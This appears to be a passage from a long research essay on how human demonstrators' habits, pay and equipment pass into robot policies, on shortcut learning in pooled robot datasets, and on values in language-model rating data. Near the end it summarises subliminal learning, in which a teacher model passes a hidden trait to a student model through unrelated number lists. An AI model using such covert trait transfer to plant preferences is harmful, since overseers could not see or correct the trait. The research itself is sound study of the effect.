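On Square, a Worse demonstration takes 1.93 times as long to record as a Better one, and the team needs 1.55 times as many to reach the same success rate, so the total recording time is about 3 times as long. Replacing the Better operators with the Worse ones therefore saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third as much per hour. If the robot has 100 seconds to finish, the threshold is 0.47 of the Better operators' hourly wage. For a team that already has 40 Better demonstrations and wants to add 40 Worse ones, the two thresholds fall to about 0.24 and 0.35, because some of the new data is wasted in the mixture.

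Actual wages may not vary that much. A US job advert from June 2026, OpenTrain AI's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), offers $30 to $55 an hour. Even if beginners earned the bottom of that range and experts the top, the ratio would be 0.55, above all of these thresholds. The calculation leaves out the cost of resetting the scene, discarding failed attempts and training the operators.

It also treats skill as fixed, although pay could change how the same person demonstrates. An operator paid per accepted recording has a reason to hurry and do the least that passes inspection, while one paid by the hour has no reason to hurry and may have a reason to make the work last. A robot trained to imitate these operators would inherit either habit, much as a driving system would inherit rolling stops from drivers paid per delivery.

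Reported wages are mostly by the hour or day. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports about 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day for people who wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes, with no robot present. Tesla offered people up to $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits, according to Fortune (2024). SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), citing the news site Rest of World, reports that workers at one Shanghai startup fold clothes, stack blocks and open and close a microwave door hundreds of times. That much repetition could make people fast, careless or bored, and each would affect the data differently.

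At least one large collector of robot data measures how fast its operators work. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of recordings, reports that six operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Much of an operator's slowness can therefore be inexperience. A manager who rewarded operators for speed would push them to go faster still, but these figures don't show that any manager did so.

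The mechanism is therefore plausible, but these sources describe wages and working conditions and don't compare demonstrations recorded under different terms. A company could run that comparison cheaply by randomly assigning the same operators to hourly pay on some days and a fee per recording on others. It would keep the robots and tasks the same and train a policy on each half of the data.

Without such a test, it's easy to read too much into how people work. *DO ANDROIDS DREAM OF DOMESTIC FEATS?* (Hou, 2026) describes a training centre in Beijing with nearly 200 instructors and 100 humanoid robots, where the instructors "move slowly". They may have been told to move slowly, or they may be taking care with expensive machines or waiting for a robot that lags behind them.

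### Equipment that slows people down

Lag alone can slow operators considerably. In a simulated test, the Maniformer team asked operators to move a robot's hand to a target 2 centimetres wide. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds raised the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, because people overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and went back. By the definitions used here, this slowness is a quirk, because fixing it would take a faster video link rather than higher pay. Operators also reported discomfort sooner in a VR headset, after about 19 minutes compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

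To find out how much of this clumsiness a policy reproduces, the team trained four versions of a block-moving policy on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained deliberate pauses and detours. At 80%, the average path of the wrist in the demonstrations was 21.5 centimetres longer than in the clean set, and the policy's own path grew by 19.4 centimetres, about 90% of the extra distance. The policy reproduced only about 45% of the extra jerkiness, probably because sudden movements differ from one demonstration to the next and partly average out. The robot took 32.6 seconds to finish, compared with 25.3 seconds when trained on the clean set.

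This is good evidence of inheritance because the team controlled how much of the habit went into the data. But the evidence covers only one task and one kind of model, and the team acknowledges that some of its results come from a single training run.

Hiring rules can also affect the data. Tesla wanted people between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11 for its motion-capture work, according to Fortune, so its recordings would contain the reach and gait of people within a narrow range of heights.

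### When a flawless demonstration teaches poorly

Speed isn't always a virtue in a teacher. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, studied tasks that a robot wins or loses in the last few centimetres, such as putting the cap on a pen. A fluent operator spends about 90% of a recording carrying the cap across the table and about 10% lining it up. Since cloning weights each moment equally, its loss is

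L = (1 − α)·L_transport + α·L_alignment

where α is the share of the recording spent on alignment. With α = 0.1, nine-tenths of the training goes to the part that hardly matters. An expert also almost never gets the cap out of line, so the robot doesn't see how to recover when it does.

For the deliberate demonstrations, the researchers asked operators to move normally at first, then slow down near contact, make small corrections and sometimes approach slightly off-centre on purpose. They collected 100 deliberate and 100 fluent demonstrations for each of six tasks and tested every policy 15 times per task. The policy trained on fluent demonstrations succeeded in 40 of 90 trials, and the one trained on deliberate demonstrations succeeded in 51. On the two hardest tasks, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 20%. The deliberate recordings were longer, so part of the gain could come from having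 more data. Training more often on the near-contact moments in the fluent demonstrations raised the total only to 44 of 90. This suggests that examples of recovery helped more than extra training on those moments, though a difference of seven trials is small.

This is compatible with the robomimic result, where robots learned less well from the slower operators, because those operators were slow from lack of practice, whereas Liu and colleagues had people slow down at the point where the robot most needs examples. In the cube-picking experiment described earlier, noise in the expert's movements similarly helped the robot.

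Instructions to operators can also make the reason for an action visible. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's view and trained the robot to use the hand nearer the block. When the operators giving demonstrations already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained robot chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than chance. When the operators followed instructions to lean over and look first, it chose correctly in all 30 trials. Looking takes time, so paying operators per recording or setting a strict time limit would discourage them from doing it.

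### Filtering the recordings

Most teams deal with poor demonstrations by scoring them and dropping the worst. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) points out that this mainly filters data after collection and does little to help operators improve while they work.

Demonstrations are often scored by smoothness, since beginners tend to wobble and correct themselves. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) calculates a score by breaking the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and adding up their power, on the reasoning that jerky movement contains more high frequencies. Using this score to remove half the robomimic demonstrations for the Square task left an average quality label of 2.47, on a scale from 1 (Worse) to 3 (Better), compared with 1.99 for random removal and 2.67 for perfect removal.

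However, the published formula may owe this success to something other than smoothness. By a standard result, Parseval's theorem, the total power of a recording with T steps is

Σ |X(Ω)|² = T · Σ |x(t)|²

where x(t) is the hand's position at step t and X(Ω) the strength of frequency Ω. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions. Shuffling them would turn a graceful movement into a frantic one without changing the score at all, but doubling the length of a recording would roughly quadruple it. Unless the software leaves out some frequencies, the filter mostly removes long recordings. On robomimic that picks out the Worse operators anyway.

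Sojib and colleagues also collected demonstrations from five older adults at a retirement facility, who taught a robot to open a microwave. They report that filtered data gave higher success and smoother movement than unfiltered data. But if some participants were slow because they wanted a slow robot in their kitchen, such a filter would discard that preference as a defect.

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) tested whether scores that spot bad demonstrations also select data that trains good robots. The dataset had 80 simulated demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate, and in 64 of them the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. For each of seven scores, Bedi kept the 60 highest-ranked demonstrations. Detection accuracy in the table is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good demonstration above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5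 is equivalent to guessing.

| Score used to filter | Detection accuracy | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the gripper opens | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Similarity to the average good demonstration | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Low variation in the commands | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| No filter | – | 3.3% |
| Only the 16 good demonstrations | – | 93.3% |

The score that was most accurate at detecting failed attempts produced one of the worst robots, and across all seven scores, detection accuracy had almost no relation to the robot's success. Five of the scores had looked perfect or nearly perfect before Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length. They had been measuring duration, because failed attempts ran to the time limit and good ones stopped early.

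Only 16 good demonstrations were available, so any set of 60 had to contain at least 44 bad ones, or 73%, compared with 80% before filtering. Yet this small change raised success from 3.3% to 90%, which suggests that a few particular recordings decided the outcome. Success with the smoothness score also varied widely between repeated runs. The similarity score had the further advantage of using information about what good demonstrations looked like. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer one score over another, but a team clearly has to train a policy on the demonstrations its filter keeps before it can trust the filter.

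### Guessing what the teacher meant

Another approach keeps all the recordings and corrects them. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that every demonstrated action equals the action the person intended plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the model replace each recorded action with any other within a distance Δ, and trains it to find the most consistent policy those replacements allow. When Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behavior cloning.

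In the main test, 20 people each used a joystick for two minutes to make a robot arm play air hockey, sometimes missing the puck. Over 50 runs per method, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often and took less time per hit than robots trained with ordinary cloning or two rival methods. In simulations, performance first rose with Δ and then fell, because a large enough Δ lets the model smooth away details that the person intended. Setting Δ far too high can make the result worse than ordinary cloning.

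The method assumes that all the teachers are trying to show one simple policy. That is reasonable for hitting a puck, but less so when people differ on purpose. If one operator approaches a cup at 10 centimetres a second and another at 20, a Δ of 5 lets the model settle on 15, a pace that neither chose. The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the operators move at half the speed they would like because the video lags, the simplest policy consistent with their demonstrations is also slow.

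### Running faster than the teacher

If slowness is the main thing a robot inherited, engineers can try to remove it directly. Guo and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, SAIL and DemoSpeedup, that train policies to run faster than their demonstrations, and a third that adjusts the timing of demonstrations to even out differences between operators. Their measurements suggest that if a policy trained on Worse operators moved twice as fast without making more mistakes, it could nearly catch up on Square, where most of the gap is lateness, but would remain well behind on Can. Evening out the pace might also reduce the harm from mixing operators, if conflicting speeds cause it.

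The robot itself sets some limits on speed. The Maniformer team found that a slow gripper delays the whole arm. Each 100 milliseconds of gripper delay adds about 200 milliseconds to every pick-and-place, because the gripper closes once and opens once. A uniform speed-up would also shorten the careful alignment that Liu and colleagues asked their operators to lengthen. It would make more sense to speed up only the movement across the table and keep the operator's pace for the last few centimetres, unless the operator crossed the table slowly because someone was standing nearby.

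## Shortcuts learned from pooled robot datasets

One laboratory can record only a limited number of robot demonstrations, so researchers pool recordings from many laboratories. The pooled data reflects each laboratory's robot, camera and furniture, as well as its operators' habits. A model trained on this data can base its actions on the surroundings, even when it has been told to do something else.

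### What the pools contain

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) introduced OXE, a pool of 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. According to DeepMind's *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, collecting such a varied dataset would have cost too much for any single laboratory.

The Franka arm appears in more of the pooled datasets and scenes than any other robot, but the xArm and Google's own robot supply the most recordings, because a few of the datasets that used them are very large. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that these three robots and Kuka's iiwa arm account for over 85% of the recordings. Most of the skills involve picking things up and putting them down. Each laboratory presumably had reasons for what it recorded, but nobody planned the overall mix of robots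 and skills.

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on part of the pool, using one camera view from each dataset. They did not align the directions in which different robots measure movement, so the same command can move two robots in very different ways. A model therefore has to infer from the image which robot it is controlling, and learning what each laboratory looks like would help it do so.

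Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) planned their dataset, *DROID*, as a single project. Fifty people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe recorded 350 hours of demonstrations in 52 buildings. They all used a Franka arm, which the team chose because it was reliable, fairly affordable and already available at most of the institutions.

The table compares DROID with OXE and two of the datasets inside OXE, RT-1 and BridgeData V2. RT-1 comes from Google, and BridgeData V2 mostly shows people controlling a small robot arm called WidowX.

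| Dataset | Recordings | Scenes | Recordings per scene | Different verbs in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 130,000 | 2 | 65,000 | 2 |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 | 24 | 2,500 | 82 |
| OXE | 1.4 million | 311 | 4,500 | 217 |
| DROID | 76,000 | 564 | 135 | 86 |

DROID's collectors chose the scenes and listed the tasks possible in each one. Before each recording, software picked a task from the list at random, because people might otherwise have favoured easy tasks or nearby objects. The software also occasionally prompted the collectors to move a camera, change the lighting or add an object. They usually moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes. The team therefore controlled the mix of tasks within a scene, but the mix of scenes depended on where the collectors could take a robot and what they found interesting.

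Khazatsky and colleagues tested robots on six tasks, adding either DROID or OXE to a small set of demonstrations of each task. With DROID, the success rate was 22 percentage points higher than with the next best option in familiar conditions, and 17 points higher when they changed the objects or added clutter. To see whether variety was responsible, they compared 7,362 DROID recordings from 20 scenes with the same number drawn at random from all of DROID. The random sample gave better results in the changed conditions. Each policy had only ten trials per task and setting, so the exact margins are uncertain.

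### Reading the task from the room

Suppose one laboratory records a robot picking up cans on a grey table, and another records a robot at a wooden table putting spoons on towels. The table predicts the right action as well as the instruction does, so nothing in behaviour cloning favours relying on the instruction. The problem appears only when someone asks for the spoon at the grey table and the robot reaches for a can.

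Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found an example in three models trained on OXE. In a simulator, they asked each model to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, as in a task that occurs only in the RT-1 data.

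To measure how varied each dataset was, the team took the first frame of every recording and used two image models to turn it into a list of numbers of length one. The diversity of a dataset is

S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)]

where x and y are the lists for two randomly chosen frames, E is the average over such pairs and t sets how similar two frames must be to count as alike. S is roughly one divided by the share of pairs that look alike. If one pair in ten is nearly identical and the rest look nothing alike, S is about 10. The same calculation with x and y from different datasets measures how far apart the datasets are, which the paper calls disparity.

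Every part of OXE was much less diverse than the ordinary image collections used for comparison, and DROID was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. Some of this is unavoidable, since pictures of a robot arm at a table have more in common than pictures from the web. It is more telling that frames from one robot dataset rarely had a close match in another, whereas the image collections overlapped.

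The instructions hardly overlapped either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset. This count probably understates how much the datasets share, because many involve similar skills and the instructions were closer in meaning than those of the image collections.

### Why variety helps

Xing and colleagues also worked out how strongly surroundings and tasks are linked in a simple pool. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v for what doesn't, such as the background. Two equally large datasets have no tasks or backgrounds in common, but within each one any task is equally likely against any background. The strength of the link, from 0 to 1, is then

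Ī(u,v) = 4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and backgrounds within both datasets, in bits. (A choice among four equally common options has two bits of variety, and a choice among 16 has four.)

| Tasks and backgrounds in each dataset | C | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 0.2 |

In every row, the background identifies the laboratory. If each laboratory records one task, the background also identifies the task. If each records four, the background only narrows eight tasks to four, so the model needs the instruction to choose among them. If both laboratories recorded the same tasks equally often, the background would not help predict the task, even if each laboratory had only one background.

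Real datasets can break the assumption that tasks and backgrounds are independent within a laboratory. In one dataset from Berkeley, people moving around the room changed the background when the tasks changed. A model could use those people to guess the task, even though nobody would have thought of them as part of the demonstration.

### Breaking the link on purpose

The team tested these ideas with a simulated Franka arm. They built pairs of datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions. They trained each model on both datasets in a pair, then tested it with the camera angles of one and the object positions of the other.

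Three kinds of model relied less on the shortcut when each dataset had more varied camera angles or when the two datasets' ranges of angles were closer together. One of the three was π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence that had already trained on large robot datasets. Models that had failed every swapped test began to pass some, and they typically stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Varying the object positions also helped the two models that received instructions, but not the one that received only images.

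More variety can also make shortcut learning worse. When the team increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one model's success rate on the swapped tests fell to zero. The extra angles had made the camera angle a better predictor of the task.

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras. At first, they filmed each of two objects from only one side. They tested the robot with the sides swapped, and a person scored how far it followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. The table shows the scores, where 0 means not at all.

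| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each filmed from its own side | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus computer-generated views from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same two objects, plus a third filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |

Training on the third object taught the model that the camera angle doesn't determine the task, and the model applied this to the first two objects too. Adding the third object increased the amount of training data, but more recordings of the original two pairings would hardly have weakened the link between camera angle and task. Editing the images to swap objects between scenes also helped, lowering the shortcut score on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25.

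These are small experiments with deliberately extreme datasets. Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts models learn from all of OXE, or test their remedies at that scale. They report that the developers of leading models from 2025, such as π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided OXE in favour of more controlled data.

Pooling also has benefits that a model could not get just by recognising laboratories. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in the Bridge data but not in the robot's own data. A large model succeeded 27.3% of the time when trained only on the robot's own data, and 75.8% when trained on the pool. Removing the Bridge data from the pool lowered the rate to 42.8%, so much of the gain probably came from demonstrations on a different robot in a different laboratory. A model can evidently learn a skill from another laboratory and still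 act on its surroundings rather than the instruction when the two conflict.

### Changing the robot in the picture

The robot is part of the surroundings in a recording. To make models depend less on its appearance, Ji and colleagues erased it from existing recordings, filled in the background, and inserted a simulated robot whose gripper followed the same path. They did this for 16 OXE datasets, using up to nine simulated robots per dataset, and produced over 4.4 million recordings.

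In simulation, policies trained only on Franka recordings did poorly on other robots. The arm's appearance would have mattered little if the policies had learned only how a gripper should move relative to an object. They also did much worse on the Franka itself when researchers changed the lighting or covered part of the view. Adding recordings with other robots helped in all these cases, including on robots that were not in the training data.

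The team then fine-tuned two general-purpose models, OpenVLA and π0, on recordings originally made with a WidowX arm. They tested both models on a Franka arm with its standard gripper and with an unfamiliar one that had coloured pads. Using the full set of inserted robots improved average success by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0. The comparison models had the same number of training steps on the original recordings, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the number of trials, 40 per gripper for each model.

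Changing the robot's appearance does not change the operator's behaviour. If someone took a slow, roundabout path in one demonstration, the method can produce up to nine more demonstrations of the same path. A model trained on them may well learn the path as part of the task, since it stays the same whichever robot appears. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes all the robots can use a similar strategy.

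The method also discards paths that the new robot can't reach. In two datasets, this affected so many WidowX versions that the team left that robot out.

### Equal weights still favour something

Engineers can also change how much each recording counts. Training usually gives every recorded moment equal weight, which favours whatever takes up the most time, as the pen-capping task showed. If a recording is 90% reaching for a cup and 10% steering around a vase, reaching dominates the training.

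Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyse a simple case in which the learned setting θ is an average of the settings that suit each behaviour:

θ = Σ ρᵢθᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the share of the data that shows behaviour i. Suppose 90% of the data shows reaching, which needs no sidestep, and 10% shows avoiding the vase, which needs a sidestep of 10 centimetres. A robot that learns the average moves 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 centimetre to the side and hits the vase. A large network can learn both behaviours if it can tell the situations apart, so the effect should usually be milder in practice.

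The obvious fix of giving each behaviour the same total weight ignores how hard each one is to learn. Parekh and colleagues use the example of throwing a ball at a moving target and dropping one into a large bin. With equal weights, the robot may still learn to drop the ball far more accurately than it throws. The weights also depend on how someone divides the data into behaviours. Picking up gets half the weight if the two behaviours are picking up and pouring, but two-thirds if picking up cups and picking up plates count separately.

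Their own method gives more weight to behaviours whose error is furthest above a target. Each target estimates the lowest error the model could reach on that behaviour if the weights were chosen to suit it. Without targets, a behaviour that people perform inconsistently would keep gaining weight, because no model can predict it well. The method needs no human supervision, but it rests on a judgement that the robot should do everything about as well as the data allow, and someone who cared more about some behaviours than others would choose different weights.

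Teams make such choices even when they aren't trying to correct anything. In the tests of DROID, half of each training batch came from the local demonstrations and half from DROID. If there were 50 local demonstrations, similar in length to DROID's, each would count about 1,500 times as much as one from DROID. Khazatsky and colleagues report that this split worked well.

### Labelling each action as better or worse than expected

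Conditioning is another way to deal with mixed recordings. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, introduced earlier, uses a positive or negative label for each action.

People first judge whether each recorded attempt succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A separate model, the value function, learns from these rewards to predict roughly how many steps remain until success. The advantage of an action is then

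A = (reward over the next few steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

where V is the value function's estimate, a negative number of steps. If it predicts 100 steps left now and 80 left ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has gained ten steps on the prediction. Actions above a threshold for their task get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one.

Amin and colleagues trained the robot model on all the actions with their labels. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task, marking every action as positive. Next, they let the robot try the task itself. In some attempts, an expert took over to correct mistakes, and they marked those corrections as positive too. They then updated the value function, relabelled the data and trained the model again. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the positive label.

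Two rounds of this raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded successfully per hour by 50%, without human corrections. For box assembly, the success rate per hour first dropped and then doubled. Two other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same folding data did much worse, so how the labels are used seems to matter as well as the data.

The most relevant test for inherited habits involved a T-shirt that the robot often folded with its collar facing down. The team counted only collar-up shirts as successes and collected two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time. The standard folding task only required a folded shirt on the stack within 200 seconds, so someone had to decide that the collar mattered before the labels could target it.

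Whether the labels remove a habit depends on how it affects success and time.

| Habit in the recordings | Likely effect of asking for positive actions |
|---|---|
| Fumbling that other recordings avoid | Less of it |
| A mistake that raters count as failure | Less of it |
| A detail that affects neither time nor success | No change |
| Slow, careful movement that prevents unrecorded harm | Less of it |
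| A habit in the expert corrections | Training treats it as good |

An operator who slows down near a child would fall behind the predicted time and tend to get negative labels, unless the raters counted moving fast near the child as a failure. If a robot learned to hurry as a result, that preference would come from the time penalty the designers wrote into the reward, not from an operator.

Marking every correction as positive assumes that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, but note that experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as overall speed. If an expert always pauses before taking hold of a cup, the model learns the pause as part of a good correction.

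The value function can also hide differences between laboratories. Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps in one laboratory and 200 in another, and the value function can identify the laboratory from the background. An operator on course to finish in 180 steps in the slow laboratory gets positive labels, while one on course for 110 in the fast laboratory gets negative ones. The labels favour the quicker recordings within each laboratory, but not the faster laboratory's methods. A robot asked for good actions in the slow laboratory's kitchen could therefore remain slow.

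Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and conclude that scores become less trustworthy as they become easier to produce and more frequent. They class the value function behind π\*0.6 with other learned scorers, whose reliability depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data. For tasks unlike those in the data, an action's label may therefore be weak evidence of whether the action was good.

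The labels don't directly stop the robot from associating a room with a task either. If every recording in a room shows a robot picking up a can, the actions labelled good and those labelled bad all come from that task. Letting the robot practise other tasks in the same room could help, because raters would mark an attempt as a failure whenever the robot did the wrong task.

### Which of these are values

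Choosing a task by the colour of the table is a quirk, because the association reflects where the laboratories happened to work and serves no goal. Dependence on the look of the robot's arm is a quirk for the same reason. A robot that keeps reaching for a Coke can may look as if it wants one. Putting the same objects in another room would help to distinguish a shortcut from a real preference for cans, which should survive the move.

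The neglect of rare behaviours is harder to classify. The operators in the vase example wanted both to reach the cup and to spare the vase. If a robot trained on their recordings consistently reached its goal at the expense of nearby objects, it would have inherited a value, by the definition used here, that none of the operators held. That value would come from how much of the recorded time each behaviour took up. The analysis by Parekh and colleagues suggests this could happen, but nobody has shown it in a model trained on a large pooled dataset.

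Operators' preferences, such as speed over care, can also become inherited values. The earlier experiments showed that robots copy an operator's pace, but the studies of pooled data mostly measured whether the robot did the right task, so they provide good evidence of quirks and very little evidence about values. Pooling could dilute one laboratory's customs, or the robot could still follow them in rooms that look like that laboratory.

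### Records that would help an auditor

DROID stores an identifier for each collector and marks whether each attempt succeeded, and it includes about 16,000 unsuccessful attempts. An auditor could use the identifiers to compare one person's recordings across scenes and different people's recordings in the same scene. A habit that one person shows across scenes is more likely to be a preference or a matter of skill, while a habit that different people show in the same scene probably comes from the furniture, the equipment or the local instructions. The comparison would work best if several people had recorded in each building, which projects could plan for.

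*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that records the robot and its cameras, the definition of success, who or what controlled the robot (including any earlier version of the model), and why each recording was included in the training set or left out. The software locks the list of recordings before training, then links it to the resulting model, its test results and the decision to release it. An auditor could therefore check whether a habit came directly from people or from an earlier model that had copied them.

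AI models make most of the decisions about which recordings to keep, so they can also shape the data. On 500 recordings of 25 tasks, they agreed with human experts 96.4% of the time and accepted about four of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected. Individual people agreed with one another 98% of the time. But high overall agreement can hide a consistent bias, such as a tendency to reject slow but careful demonstrations. This software keeps the rejected recordings and the reasons for rejecting them, so people can check for such a bias.

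Tests in unfamiliar places can reveal a shortcut even when the records are poor. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared pairs of models 612 times, using scenes and tasks they chose themselves and without knowing which model was which. A model that relied on one laboratory's background should do badly there. But all the evaluators used the same kind of robot that was used to collect DROID, and a habit common to every DROID operator could look normal at all seven universities.

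## Values in the example answers and ratings that train language models

A language model trained only on internet text can continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers use two main kinds of data to turn it into an assistant. Example answers show what a good reply looks like, and the model learns to imitate them through behaviour cloning. Ratings record which of two replies to the same message someone preferred.

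Contractors produce much of the example answers and ratings data, following instructions from the company that pays them. Volunteers have written open datasets, and users add ratings when they click thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply. These user ratings have some of the weaknesses of other engagement data. Models also write answers and rate them. Preferences can enter this data at the same points where they enter a driving log.

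### How ratings enlarge a small preference

Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If raters choose A 60% of the time, its score ends up ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well without moving too far from its earlier behaviour, μ. The ideal solution is

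π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β)

where a smaller β gives the scores more influence. As with conditioning, a habit unrelated to anything the raters care about stays at its old rate.

A habit that raters like only slightly can become much more common. Suppose an assistant uses a certain word in 1% of its replies, and raters compare pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include that word. With β set to 0.1, a common value, the formula gives these results.

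| How often raters pick the reply with the word | Share of replies with the word after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 52% | 2.2% |
| 55% | 7.0% |
| 60% | 37% |

In the last row, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are in effect raised to the tenth power, which multiplies the word's odds by about 58. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the increase would usually be smaller.

Ratings may have contributed to ChatGPT's well-known frequent use of "delve". One popular explanation is that many raters lived in African countries such as Nigeria, where the word is said to be more common in formal English. But raters anywhere might prefer replies that sound polished, especially if they are in a hurry and take formal words as a sign of care. The word could also come from the example answers, or from academic writing in the original training text.

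A developer could narrow down why a model uses a word more often by counting that word in the model's output before and after each stage of training. If the word became more common after training on ratings, the developer could ask raters from several countries to choose between replies that differ only in that word. A preference for the word in only one country would suggest the influence of regional English, while a preference in all of them would suggest a general taste for formal prose.

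### Counting the values in a dataset

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three public datasets for the human values they contain. Anthropic's HH-RLHF holds pairs of conversations with an assistant, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons holds answers from a model that searches the web. Alpaca GPT-4 pairs instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote.

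The team built a list of values by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value". They assigned a value to each paper they kept, based on its main theme, then grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. Their agreement on a shared trial set of 200 texts was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

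Information seeking, meaning the pursuit of facts for immediate use, accounted for 37% of the labels. Wisdom and knowledge, meaning learning for its own sake or for later use, accounted for 31%. Next were duty and accountability (9.5%), civility and tolerance (7.6%), empathy and helpfulness (6.1%), well-being and peace (5.9%), and justice and human or animal rights (3.1%).

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. Its accuracy was about 80%, and when people checked 500 of its labels, they agreed with 84% of them. It was worst at recognising empathy and well-being, which the team attributes to a shortage of examples. That can't be the whole reason, because justice was the rarest category and the classifier recognised it best.

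| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards useful information and away from civic and social values. They reasonably worry that so few examples about rights won't be varied enough to train a model to handle such questions well.

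The table is much weaker evidence about what models learn from the ratings. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected versions, and the classifier found almost none. This may be partly because the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a longer conversation it may never reach the final reply, which is usually where the two versions differ. For WebGPT, the audit used one answer from each pair, whether or not raters had preferred it, and for Alpaca it used example answers without ratings.

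The labels also reflect a conversation's topic more than the position the assistant takes. In one text labeled as justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" In another text, labeled as civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women. The assistant proposes renaming women "Wombo", and a rater chose that reply. Doubling the number of such texts would raise the dataset's civility score but make the model less civil.

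Very small shares are unreliable because the classifier gets one label in six wrong. For WebGPT, 0.04% is about eight answers out of 19,578, and the classifier could easily miss that many or include that many by mistake.

Even a perfect count of the values in the training data wouldn't show what a trained model prefers. A model trained on thousands of answers to factual questions might still refuse every request to help with a crime. To find out what the ratings add, an auditor could label the values in only the final replies and compare the preferred replies with the rejected ones. The auditor could then train one model on the actual ratings and another on the same pairs with the preferred reply picked at random, which would show whether the difference appears in the model's output.

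### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Auditing text for values can find only those that are visible in it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that training data can also transmit traits that aren't visible, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait.

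Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They told the teacher in a hidden instruction that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. From 30,000 replies, they removed any that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained the student, which began as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these numbers. They trained a control student on numbers from a model that had not been given such an instruction.

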